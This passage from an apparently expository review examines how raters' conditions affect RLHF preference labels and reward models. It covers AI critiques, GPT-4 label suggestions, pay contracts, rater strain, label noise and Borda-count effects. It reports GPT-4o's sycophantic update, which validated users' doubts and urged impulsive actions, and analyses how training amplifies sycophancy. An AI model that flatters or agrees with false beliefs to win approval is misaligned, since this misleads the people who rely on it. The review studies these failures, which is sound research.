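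This kind of critique improves a label by correcting a belief, and the rater can check it herself instead of trusting the assistant. It is riskier when she can't check it. If the assistant falsely claimed that a clean log hid a failure, it would mislead her just as the hidden error did. A critique that lists true but trivial faults in only one answer could also change which considerations seem important to her, without correcting any belief that mattered.

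Errors that look convincing are the hard test of whether help improves raters' judgments. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on AI assistance has not. A fair test would need outputs with known errors, to measure how many more errors raters catch with help, and outputs without errors, to measure how often a critique persuades raters to reject a correct answer.

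### Suggested labels

Giving raters a ready-made label is a cruder kind of help, because it comes without a reason. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied its effects in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In their main task, annotators decided which of 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. This is classification rather than a choice between AI answers, but it also leaves room for judgement.

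Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text with a notice that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people annotated each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on how they were presented. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to as much as 38%, with the largest increase when the labels were already highlighted. People did not work faster with suggestions, but in the New York task they felt more confident and thought they understood the work better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so the suggestions did not make them stop reading altogether.

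The findings also changed. When annotators worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motivation for vaccination, with 4 cases in the 200 quotes. With text suggestions from GPT-4, it had 19. A researcher would draw a different conclusion about why New Yorkers got vaccinated depending on whether the annotators had seen those suggestions first.

Schroeder and colleagues used the majority of unassisted annotators as their baseline, which cannot show whether the new labels were worse. Those annotators had only low to medium agreement on the codebook. With 20 themes to consider, they may have overlooked some that GPT-4 correctly pointed out, in which case the suggestions corrected later annotators' understanding of the text. Or they may have read the quotes properly, and the suggestions may have replaced later annotators' judgement with a plausible but mistaken interpretation.

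The experiment does show that the assisted labels are unsuitable for grading the model that suggested them. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Researchers could learn more by including some suggestions that are clearly wrong. If annotators reject these and accept the good ones, they are using the suggestions as reminders and checking them against the text. If they accept both at similar rates, the suggestions are determining the labels, and a developer who pays five people to review each one mostly gets repeats of the model's label.

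## Do pay, strain and the rater's purpose change labels?

Raters have their own reasons for the labels they give. A contractor may want to finish the batch and get the next contract, while a user who clicks thumbs-up may be pleased or relieved. Either might also be trying to teach the model something, and what people want a model to learn can differ from what they would choose for themselves.

### Choosing in order to teach

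*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people choose differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Participants always played the second role, responding to 24 proposals for splitting $10 that offered them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair.

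One group learned that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. They saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The control group heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and about as many fair ones. The gap on unfair offers was roughly 0.36 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, as estimated from the reported test statistics.

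These participants had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, since they expected to play against the AI for larger bonuses. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from people training an AI for themselves.

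Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, and leave open whether the effect would hold at higher stakes.

The change in behaviour can persist after people stop training the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. When participants returned for another session and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept to their altered behaviour. The researchers call this a habit, but people who had repeatedly turned down $2 may instead have come to see it as unacceptable, which would be a change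 of standard. If something similar happens in labelling work, a rater who moves to a new project could carry over the standards of the last one.

Participants' motives are less clear. The researchers did not ask about them, and Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future.

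Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated fairness from self-interest by changing the task so that the AI would learn to respond to proposals made in a later session by the participants themselves or by other participants. Participants who expected to make those proposals had two selfish reasons to accept a low offer, since they would keep the money and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is evidence against calculated self-interest, but participants could also have deliberated and decided that an AI shouldn't accept bad deals.

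*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) narrows the finding. Some participants could consent to AI training and choose whether to read how the AI would use their data. Most consented, and most did not read the information. Those who consented without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A second experiment found similar changes with brief and detailed notices. Because participants chose whether to read, those who did may have cared more about fairness from the start. The 2023 experiments are less open to this objection because they randomly assigned who received the information.

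None of these studies collected preference labels, and their control condition has no equivalent among hired raters, who generally know that their work trains a model. But the experiments raise the question of what a rater thinks the label is for. A rater might find the warm answer about the presentation more comforting and choose it for herself, but choose the brisk one for training because she believes a chatbot should not talk like a friend.

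Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a source of bias in the data, which is right if the aim is to learn how people act when no AI is involved. But choices made with the AI in mind may be better evidence of how people want an AI to split money. Those choices still depend on people's guesses about the training. The 2023 participants did not know whether the AI would learn to be fair or to maximise its own earnings, and Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt their choices if they knew.

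### Paying for careful labels

Reading two long answers properly takes effort, and a buyer who sees only the label can't tell whether the rater made that effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, represent this with a simple model. A rater treats each item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would pick answer A with probability p, then

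P(label for A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

Suppose raters choose the warm answer 73% of the time when they are careful, but they are careful only 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The warm answer's overall share then falls to 64%, and the score gap that a reward model learns between the two answers falls from 1 to about 0.57.

The company wants a high η, but careful labeling takes effort from the rater. The usual remedy is to compare some of the rater's labels with an expert's. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful rater can legitimately disagree with the expert. The quality of the finished model is no better a guide, because it is known only late and reflects the work of many raters. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring self-consistency instead, meaning how well a rater's own answers agree with each other.

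This can reveal effort because a rater with a firm preference on every pair will give matching answers to a repeated pair if she is careful both times. If she flips a coin at least once, her answers match half the time. If η is the share of items she rates carefully, her expected agreement with herself is (1 + η²)/2, which is about 91% if she is careful on nine items in ten and 63% if she is careful on half.

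The company can then tie pay to the result. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts:

- A *binary* contract has two levels of pay, for example a bonus for everyone above a threshold.
- A *linear* contract makes pay rise steadily with the average monitored quality.

Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality directly. With n checked items, and I standing for how much one checked item reveals about the rater's quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

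binary: 1 / √(I × n × log n)  linear: 1 / (I × n)

Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a binary one. The paper proves that no other contract makes the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than a linear one does. This result depends on raters being able to adjust their effort by any amount. Frick and colleagues (2023) had shown that when raters can choose only among separate levels of effort, binary contracts do best.

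The assumption that inattentive raters choose at random, as if flipping a coin, is the weak point for preference labels, since these raters may instead follow a cue such as position or length. If the inattentive 40% of choices in the example all went to the brisk answer, the warm one would get 44% and lose its majority. A rater who follows a cue could also pass a self-consistency check and collect the bonus, as long as the check kept the cue the same, while a rater who thinks hard about close calls and sometimes changes her mind would earn less. A bonus for matching an expert has a different fault, since it pays raters to guess what the expert likes.

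The model also leaves out raters who want to influence the outcome. Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with Hao and Duan's (2024), in which simulated raters misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. People in the ultimatum game also made choices that could steer the system, though without lying, and better pay for careful reading would not stop that.

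It is uncertain whether performance pay makes people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong and whether participants had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong. They also varied whether participants could earn a bonus for good performance, but the bonus had no consistent effect.

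Performance pay should have had a good chance of working here, because the tables contain a right answer. But each person reviewed only ten suggestions, and many may already have been as careful as they were going to be. The experiment also doesn't show how a bonus would affect someone in the third month of a labelling contract. Earlier research on crowd work is also divided. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which performance pay increased engagement and two that found no effect. They report that higher fixed pay does not reliably improve labels either.

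Extra work had a clearer effect than extra money. When participants had to enter the correct value after flagging an error, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A similar effect could push preference labels in one direction. For example, if raters must write an explanation only when they mark one answer as much better, they have a reason to mark it as slightly better instead.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic trait. A buyer may therefore gain more from changing who reviews AI suggestions than from paying the same people for accuracy.

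### Raters under strain

Some labelling work is distressing. People who review harmful content for AI companies may read about abuse or suicide for hours, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained distress of this kind changes what raters reward. By a rater's state they mean her current mood, attention and ability to regulate her emotions. They define three terms:

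- A *rater state shift* is a systematic and sustained change in that state during the work, shaped by working conditions and wider pressures.
- A *rater state confound* occurs when the label reflects the state instead of a stable judgement about the answers.
- *Correlated rater state bias* is the result when many raters share the same confound.

In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, each answer's score depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns from the average over the states in the data. Suppose rested raters split evenly between the warm and the brisk answer, while strained raters choose the warm one 80% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the warm answer is chosen 59% of the time overall, and collecting more labels from the same workforce would not change that figure.

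Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers may rotate between reviewing harmful material and comparing chatbot answers, and the strain of the first task may affect their judgment in the second. Or the answers they compare may themselves be distressing.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect this kind of shift to look different from ordinary disagreement. The same rater would judge differently as her state changed, and raters working under similar conditions could shift in the same direction. The paper also proposes a possible trace in the trained model, called "survival level emotional authenticity". This pattern is more intense than a generally supportive tone, and its cues include how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of the answer comes before any advice. The paper sets out five testable predictions, with minimum effect sizes for a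 first audit, and acknowledges that testing some of them requires data that only companies hold.

Nobody has yet shown this effect in preference labels. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and its proposed trace still needs validation. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who compare answers. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because an exhausted rater might prefer warm answers or might find gushing ones unbearable.

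Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing whether strain changes labels. They often include the time of each label, but usually omit the rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks. A company with those records could have raters judge the same ordinary pairs before and after a period of distressing work, and compare them with colleagues who spent that time on neutral material. Scheduling the distressing work at random would help separate its effect from differences between the people who take it on.

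If a model is too validating, auditing its outputs alone can't show that strained raters were the cause, because a developer's instructions or the reactions of relaxed users could have the same effect.

### Users' thumbs and testers' unease

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, had this fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please the user. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

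OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

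Users and hired raters label under different conditions. A user knows what they needed and may know whether the answer helped, but they choose whether to give feedback, so the data over-represent people who feel like reacting. A hired rater has to judge every pair in the batch, usually about someone else's problem and under the buyer's instructions. Someone who has just sent ChatGPT an angry account of a row with their sister may reward an answer that takes their side, while a hired rater who reads the same exchange later doesn't share the anger that makes such an answer appealing.

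The timing of feedback may also have mattered. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Similarly, the shoppers in the hindsight experiment rated the chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings was likely to do well in them, whether or not it gave better advice.

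Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts. These employees spend time with each new model and know the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. Several worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt the model was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, estimates that the checks together produced something like hundreds of signals, and says that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. The testers' unease is easier to take seriously in hindsight.

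The episode shows that two groups can judge the same model differently, and that the judgment of many users can be the worse guide to whether it is ready for release. It doesn't show that a different purpose caused the disagreement, because users and testers also differed in expertise, in how long they examined the model and in the form of their answers. It is also weak evidence that experts reliably detect sycophancy, since only a few testers raised a concern and it was vague.

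The effect of the thumbs signal is just as hard to isolate. The same update also changed memory and added fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Measuring the effect of the thumbs signal would require training otherwise identical models with and without it. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison, and it offers the explanation that the changes acted together only as an "early assessment".

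The company still changed its release process. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good. Under that rule, concerns from a few employees can outweigh approval from many more users.

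## Do the effects cancel out before they reach the trained model?

Some effects of feedback conditions cancel out. If one rater skims answer A and another skims answer B, their errors push the labels in opposite directions, and a large dataset contains plenty of both. But a deadline that applies to every rater can push thousands of labels in the same direction, which shifts the average.

### What a reward model learns from mixed conditions

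Suppose a share s of the labels for one pair comes from hurried raters and the rest from careful ones. Then

P(label for A) = s × P(A, if hurried) + (1 − s) × P(A, if careful)

With more conditions, the formula has one term for each. A reward model fits the observed share, so without information about the conditions, it fits this average.

Let A be a confident answer and B a cautious one. Hurried raters prefer A by a score gap of 1, so 73% of them pick it. Careful raters prefer B by the same gap, so 27% of them pick A. If 80% of the labels come from hurried raters, A's share is

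0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

and the learned gap is log(0.639/0.361), or +0.57. Training then favours confident answers, although most careful raters would have chosen the other one. With equal numbers of hurried and careful labels the gap would be zero, and with more careful labels it would favour B. The staffing of the project settles the ranking.

Now suppose all the raters are hurried, and a software fault reverses 20% of the labels at random. A's share is again 0.731 × 0.8 + 0.269 × 0.2, or 64%. Nobody can tell the two situations apart from this pair's labels alone. A developer who had recorded the conditions could easily do so, because only the dataset with both careful and hurried raters would split into groups at 73% and 27%.

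The difference matters because the usual repair for random flips would be a mistake in the mixed case. If a known fraction f of labels is reversed, a developer can undo the damage with

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

With f = 0.2, this correction turns 64% back into 73%. That is right if a software fault flipped 20% of the labels, but if those labels came from careful raters, the correction removes their judgement and restores the hurried raters' preference at full strength.

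The model also averages probabilities rather than gaps, so a near-unanimous minority has little influence on the result. If the careful raters prefer B by a gap of 5, over 99% of them choose it. The average gap is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which favours B, but A still gets 59% of the labels and the learned gap is +0.35, which favours A.

Even equal and opposite effects on the gap don't fully cancel. If a pair has a gap of 1 in favor of A under neutral conditions, and half the labels come from a condition that adds 1 to the gap and half from one that subtracts 1, the shares for A are 88% and 50%. They average 69%, so A still leads, but by a gap of 0.80 instead of 1.

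All this describes a perfect fit to one pair, but a real reward model has to generalise. Padmakumar and colleagues compared a model's predictions with estimates of how many people would prefer each answer. The correlation was 0.73 on the datasets that supplied the model's training data and 0.38 on two others. So a reward model may learn a distorted version of a shift in the labels, and that version won't necessarily be smaller than the original shift.

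### More raters from the same place

Large numbers of raters can also be less informative than they look. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, to raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a region. For a group of n raters who give one label each,

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike the labels within a group are than labels from different groups. If ρ is 0.1, then 100 raters carry the information of 100/10.9, or about 9 independent ones. A thousand raters from the same group carry the information of 9.9, and no number of them can exceed 10. Ten separate groups of 100 would be worth about 92.

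With 100 independent raters, a result of 64% for A has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With 9 independent raters, the margin is about 31 points, so the true preference could easily be an even split.

However, a systematic shift is a separate problem from correlation, which affects precision. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of picking A has moved by δ, the overall share of labels favoring A moves by f × δ, whether or not those raters are correlated. For example, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels moves the overall share by 3 points. Hiring from many vendors would make the estimate of that share more precise but would not remove the shift.

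The values of ρ, f and δ here are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so it may be well below or well above 0.1.

### Random flips

People usually defend preference data by saying that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. Wu tested this by reversing labels at random in HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs, and training reward models of two sizes on the result. Wu measured signal by the margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer in unaltered test pairs. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin of the smaller model (86 million parameters), and reversing 33% halved that of the larger one (2 billion).

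Accuracy, meaning how often the chosen answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu treats this as a warning that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the damage. A defender could read the same numbers as good news, since random flips shrink the gap between two answers' scores but don't change which answer is ahead until half the labels are flipped. The arithmetic of the software fault predicts much of the shrinkage. A model that fit the flipped labels perfectly would lose half of a gap of 3 at 15% flips and half of a gap of 1 at 24%.

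Shrinkage alone would also be easy to repair. If every gap halves, a developer can halve the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, and training will favor the same answers as strongly as before. But Wu's last test suggests that corruption also makes the ranking of answers worse. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers and a corrupted reward model picked the best. Shrinking all the scores uniformly wouldn't change which answer ranked first. Yet the quality of the chosen answers declined as corruption rose, and at 50% they were no better than random picks, while the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers it could choose from. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on the unaltered labels, which is itself imperfect, and did not run full RLHF training.

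The effect depends heavily on which labels are flipped. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly vanished, and the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest margins. This is worrying because people are least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the group, while a rater who wavers on close calls would reverse about half of them at most. The experiment is therefore closer to a condition that reverses every close call than to ordinary indecision.

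### Flips that follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips whose probability depends on answer length, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the same Anthropic data. It reports the accuracy of ordinary DPO and of Dr.DPO, a variant that gives less weight to pairs that fit badly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length |
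|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Random flips at 20% barely hurt either method, but the same number of length-dependent flips brought both close to guessing. With length-dependent flips, Dr.DPO did much better than plain DPO at 10% but worse from 20% on, possibly because once a model has learned the pattern in the flips, the correct labels fit badly and Dr.DPO gives them less weight. The individual figures are rough (DPO does better with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%, probably by chance), but the difference between random and length-dependent flips is much larger than that.

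Dr.DPO is one of several noise-robust methods. Label smoothing, which *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses as a baseline for both reward models and DPO, assumes every label has a fixed chance of being wrong, which keeps the model from becoming too certain. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, much like the correction for the software fault. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested label smoothing and rDPO on safety data with up to 30% random flips and found that performance declined more slowly than with plain DPO but still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

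Some shifts in labelling do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", and found that they performed almost as well when the use of the scale shifted systematically. They also stayed competitive when a quarter of the labels were randomised. This supports the view that such effects cancel out, since raters certainly differ in how freely they say "much better". The finding doesn't cover conditions that favour one kind of answer, such as the longer or the more confident one.

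More flexible noise models let the chance of a flip vary from item to item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this with a method called FA-DPO, which outperformed its rivals at every flip rate tested. Its estimates of the flip probabilities, including their link with length, were close to the true values, which the researchers knew because they used a known flipping distribution. Real labels aren't marked as flipped or unflipped, and in the example of the hurried and careful raters, it isn't even clear which group's labels should count as flips.

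### A vote among hidden conditions

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, lapses of judgement, and the instructions. In HH-RLHF, for example, raters chose the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the more harmless one in another. Developers who merge the two parts hide which question each rater was answering.

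Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. With two answers, the majority's choice ranks first. With three or more, a single set of scores may not match the preferences for every pair, and the ranking can place one answer above another that a majority prefers.

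Suppose 60% of labels come from hurried raters, who always rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% from careful raters, who always rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A wins 60% of the labels against each of the others, yet B has the highest Borda count and gets the highest score. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting. Which feedback condition prevails can therefore depend on which other answers were in the comparison.

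The rule also ignores how much is at stake for each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poorer students. If 80% of users find other content better by 1 unit and 20% find the grant information better by 20, the grant information is better on average by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the labels favour the other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant information out. Fitting the average of numerical ratings would avoid this if people could report such values on a common scale.

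The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed list of answers, and a score that can take any value for each answer. RLHF meets none of these conditions exactly. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out, a language model can write a vast range of answers, and the model changes while developers collect labels. The theorem is best read as describing the standard loss's target when context is missing.

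Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. A wide spread suggests that something unrecorded affects the labels. The method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF without being given information about it. Avoiding answers with uncertain scores then made the reward model much less likely to favor answers that users got by tricking a language model into breaking its safety rules.

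This is a useful warning, but it can't identify the missing condition or show whose labels to trust. The evidence also has to come from patterns across many prompts, because a figure of 64% for a single pair doesn't reveal what produced it.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A shift of a few points in the labels might seem too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why it can grow once a language model trains against the reward model. In the idealised version of that step,

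new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A small λ means hard optimisation.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in 70%. Raters would otherwise be evenly divided, but their working conditions raise the share who pick agreement from 50% to 53%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates that this adds 0.12 to the score gap between the two kinds of answer. With λ = 0.1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3, so the trained model agrees 59% of the time, up from 30%. With λ = 0.05, it agrees 83% of the time.

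These values of λ are only examples, and real training is messier than the formula. But the direction of the effect follows from a general result. For any feature of an answer, such as agreement with a false belief,

change in how often it appears = Cov(feature, exp(score / λ)) / average of exp(score / λ)

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. The feature becomes more common exactly when answers with it get more exponential weight, on average, than answers without it. If the starting model always or never agrees with false beliefs, the weighting can't make that agreement more common.

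Comparing average scores is enough under light optimisation, but a few very high scores can determine the result under heavy optimisation. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 0.5. Agreeing answers then have a lower average score, 0.05. With λ = 1, the model's rate of agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 71%, because the few high-scoring agreeing answers become much more likely. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, the method in Wu's last test, where more candidate answers mean heavier optimisation.

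They stress that optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores but does not create it, and they trace the bias to raters who favour agreement. Raters may not be the only source, though. Wu found that models trained on more heavily corrupted labels relied more on length. Even when half the labels were reversed, which left them with no information, the scores still tended to rank longer answers higher. A bias in a reward model is therefore weaker evidence about raters than it seems, because some of it may come from the model's own shortcuts.

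Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To use it, a developer must know about the bias and be able to measure it in each answer. This is easier when the bias favours answers that agree with a false belief than when it favours answers that appeal to people in a hurry.

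### Does it help to remove inconsistent raters?

If unreliable raters are the problem, a developer could drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average harm ratings by 13 points out of 100.

Both figures are less dramatic than they first appear. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters per prompt and counts a prompt as harmful if most of them score it above 50. Keeping only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline 18.6% may combine both kinds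 of filtering, because 17 prompts would be 18.6% of about 91, while the combined 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report a comparison with dropping half the raters at random, which would by itself change some verdicts on closely divided prompts.

Then there is the question of what "inconsistent" means here, since nobody rated the same prompt twice. The measure is

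inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one theme of harm / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

On average, people who scored low on this measure rated prompts as more harmful (the correlation was −0.65).

A ceiling on the scale could produce some of that correlation. The measure accounts for raters who score everything near 100, because the denominator shrinks along with the variation in their scores. But suppose a lenient rater gives five prompts about violence 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater ranks them the same way and would score each one 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance of her scores is 64, compared with 200 for his. If both give low scores to harmless prompts on other themes, their denominators stay large, and she counts as much more consistent than him.

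The measure has a related problem even when ratings aren't near the ceiling. Prompts on the same theme differ in severity, so a rater who distinguishes a mild request from an appalling one will vary more within the theme than one who condemns them all equally. Filtering would then remove some of the most discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a check for ceiling effects in this analysis. They could check by recalculating the correlation on themes where ratings are rarely near either end of the scale or, better, by having people rate the same prompts twice.

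So the filtering result can't settle whether careless raters make harm labels more lenient, though the correlation may still be real. The result does show that the choice of which raters to keep can change the verdict on contested prompts, particularly when each prompt has only five raters.

### What trained models have shown so far

It remains open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues report the opposing view that current methods work well enough and that the inconsistencies average out at scale. Dropping half the raters also loses half the labels, and reward models appear fairly robust to random errors. On clear-cut pairs, more labels may improve the model more than cleaner ones would.

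Some evidence shows that the conditions of feedback can change a trained system. In the delivery game, the wording of the question affected how well a simulated driver performed, and shopping chatbots trained on immediate feedback behaved very differently from those trained on hindsight feedback. But the delivery game took place in a small grid world, and a language model supplied the chatbots' training labels. Most work on noise-robust training reverses labels artificially, which lets researchers know the right answer but leaves out the raters.

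Serious errors can also go unnoticed in widely used data. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found by manual inspection, months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The bug was a software fault and didn't come from the feedback conditions, but it suggests that a trained model's apparent success is weak evidence that its labels were sound.

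A direct test would have people judge the same pairs of answers under two randomly assigned conditions, such as one minute or ten minutes per pair. Researchers would train one model on each set of labels, one on both sets combined, and one on the combined set with each label's condition recorded. To test filtering as well, they could compare a model trained on labels from the most consistent half of the raters with one trained on labels from a random half. Comparing the models would again require an outside standard, such as whether their answers are factually correct.

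## When conditions change the answer, which answer should count?

Suppose a developer shows two groups of raters, drawn from the same pool, the warm and brisk replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation. The developer asks the first group "Which answer is better?", and 70% pick the warm one. The developer asks the second group "Which answer is worse?", and 60% pick the warm one as worse, so only 40% favour it. With two answers and no ties, the questions are logically equivalent. Perhaps "better" makes people notice the comfort and "worse" makes them notice the gushing. The developer couldn't work out which figure to train on by collecting more labels.

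That depends partly on what the developer wants the labels for.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons why a rater's judgement might count.

In the role of *extension*, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every pair themselves. Good conditions are those that bring raters' choices closer to the designers', such as a detailed style guide, worked examples and checks against labels that the designers wrote. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. The InstructGPT researchers took this view openly, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when selecting raters.

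When labels serve as *evidence*, raters know something that the designers don't. They might know which reply leaves a nervous speaker better prepared, in which case the developer needs people with relevant knowledge and enough time to use it. Or they might know something about the public, such as whether most users would find the brisk reply cold. The developer then needs something like a poll, with a representative sample of raters and no model answers to guide them, and should record how the raters split instead of only which reply won.

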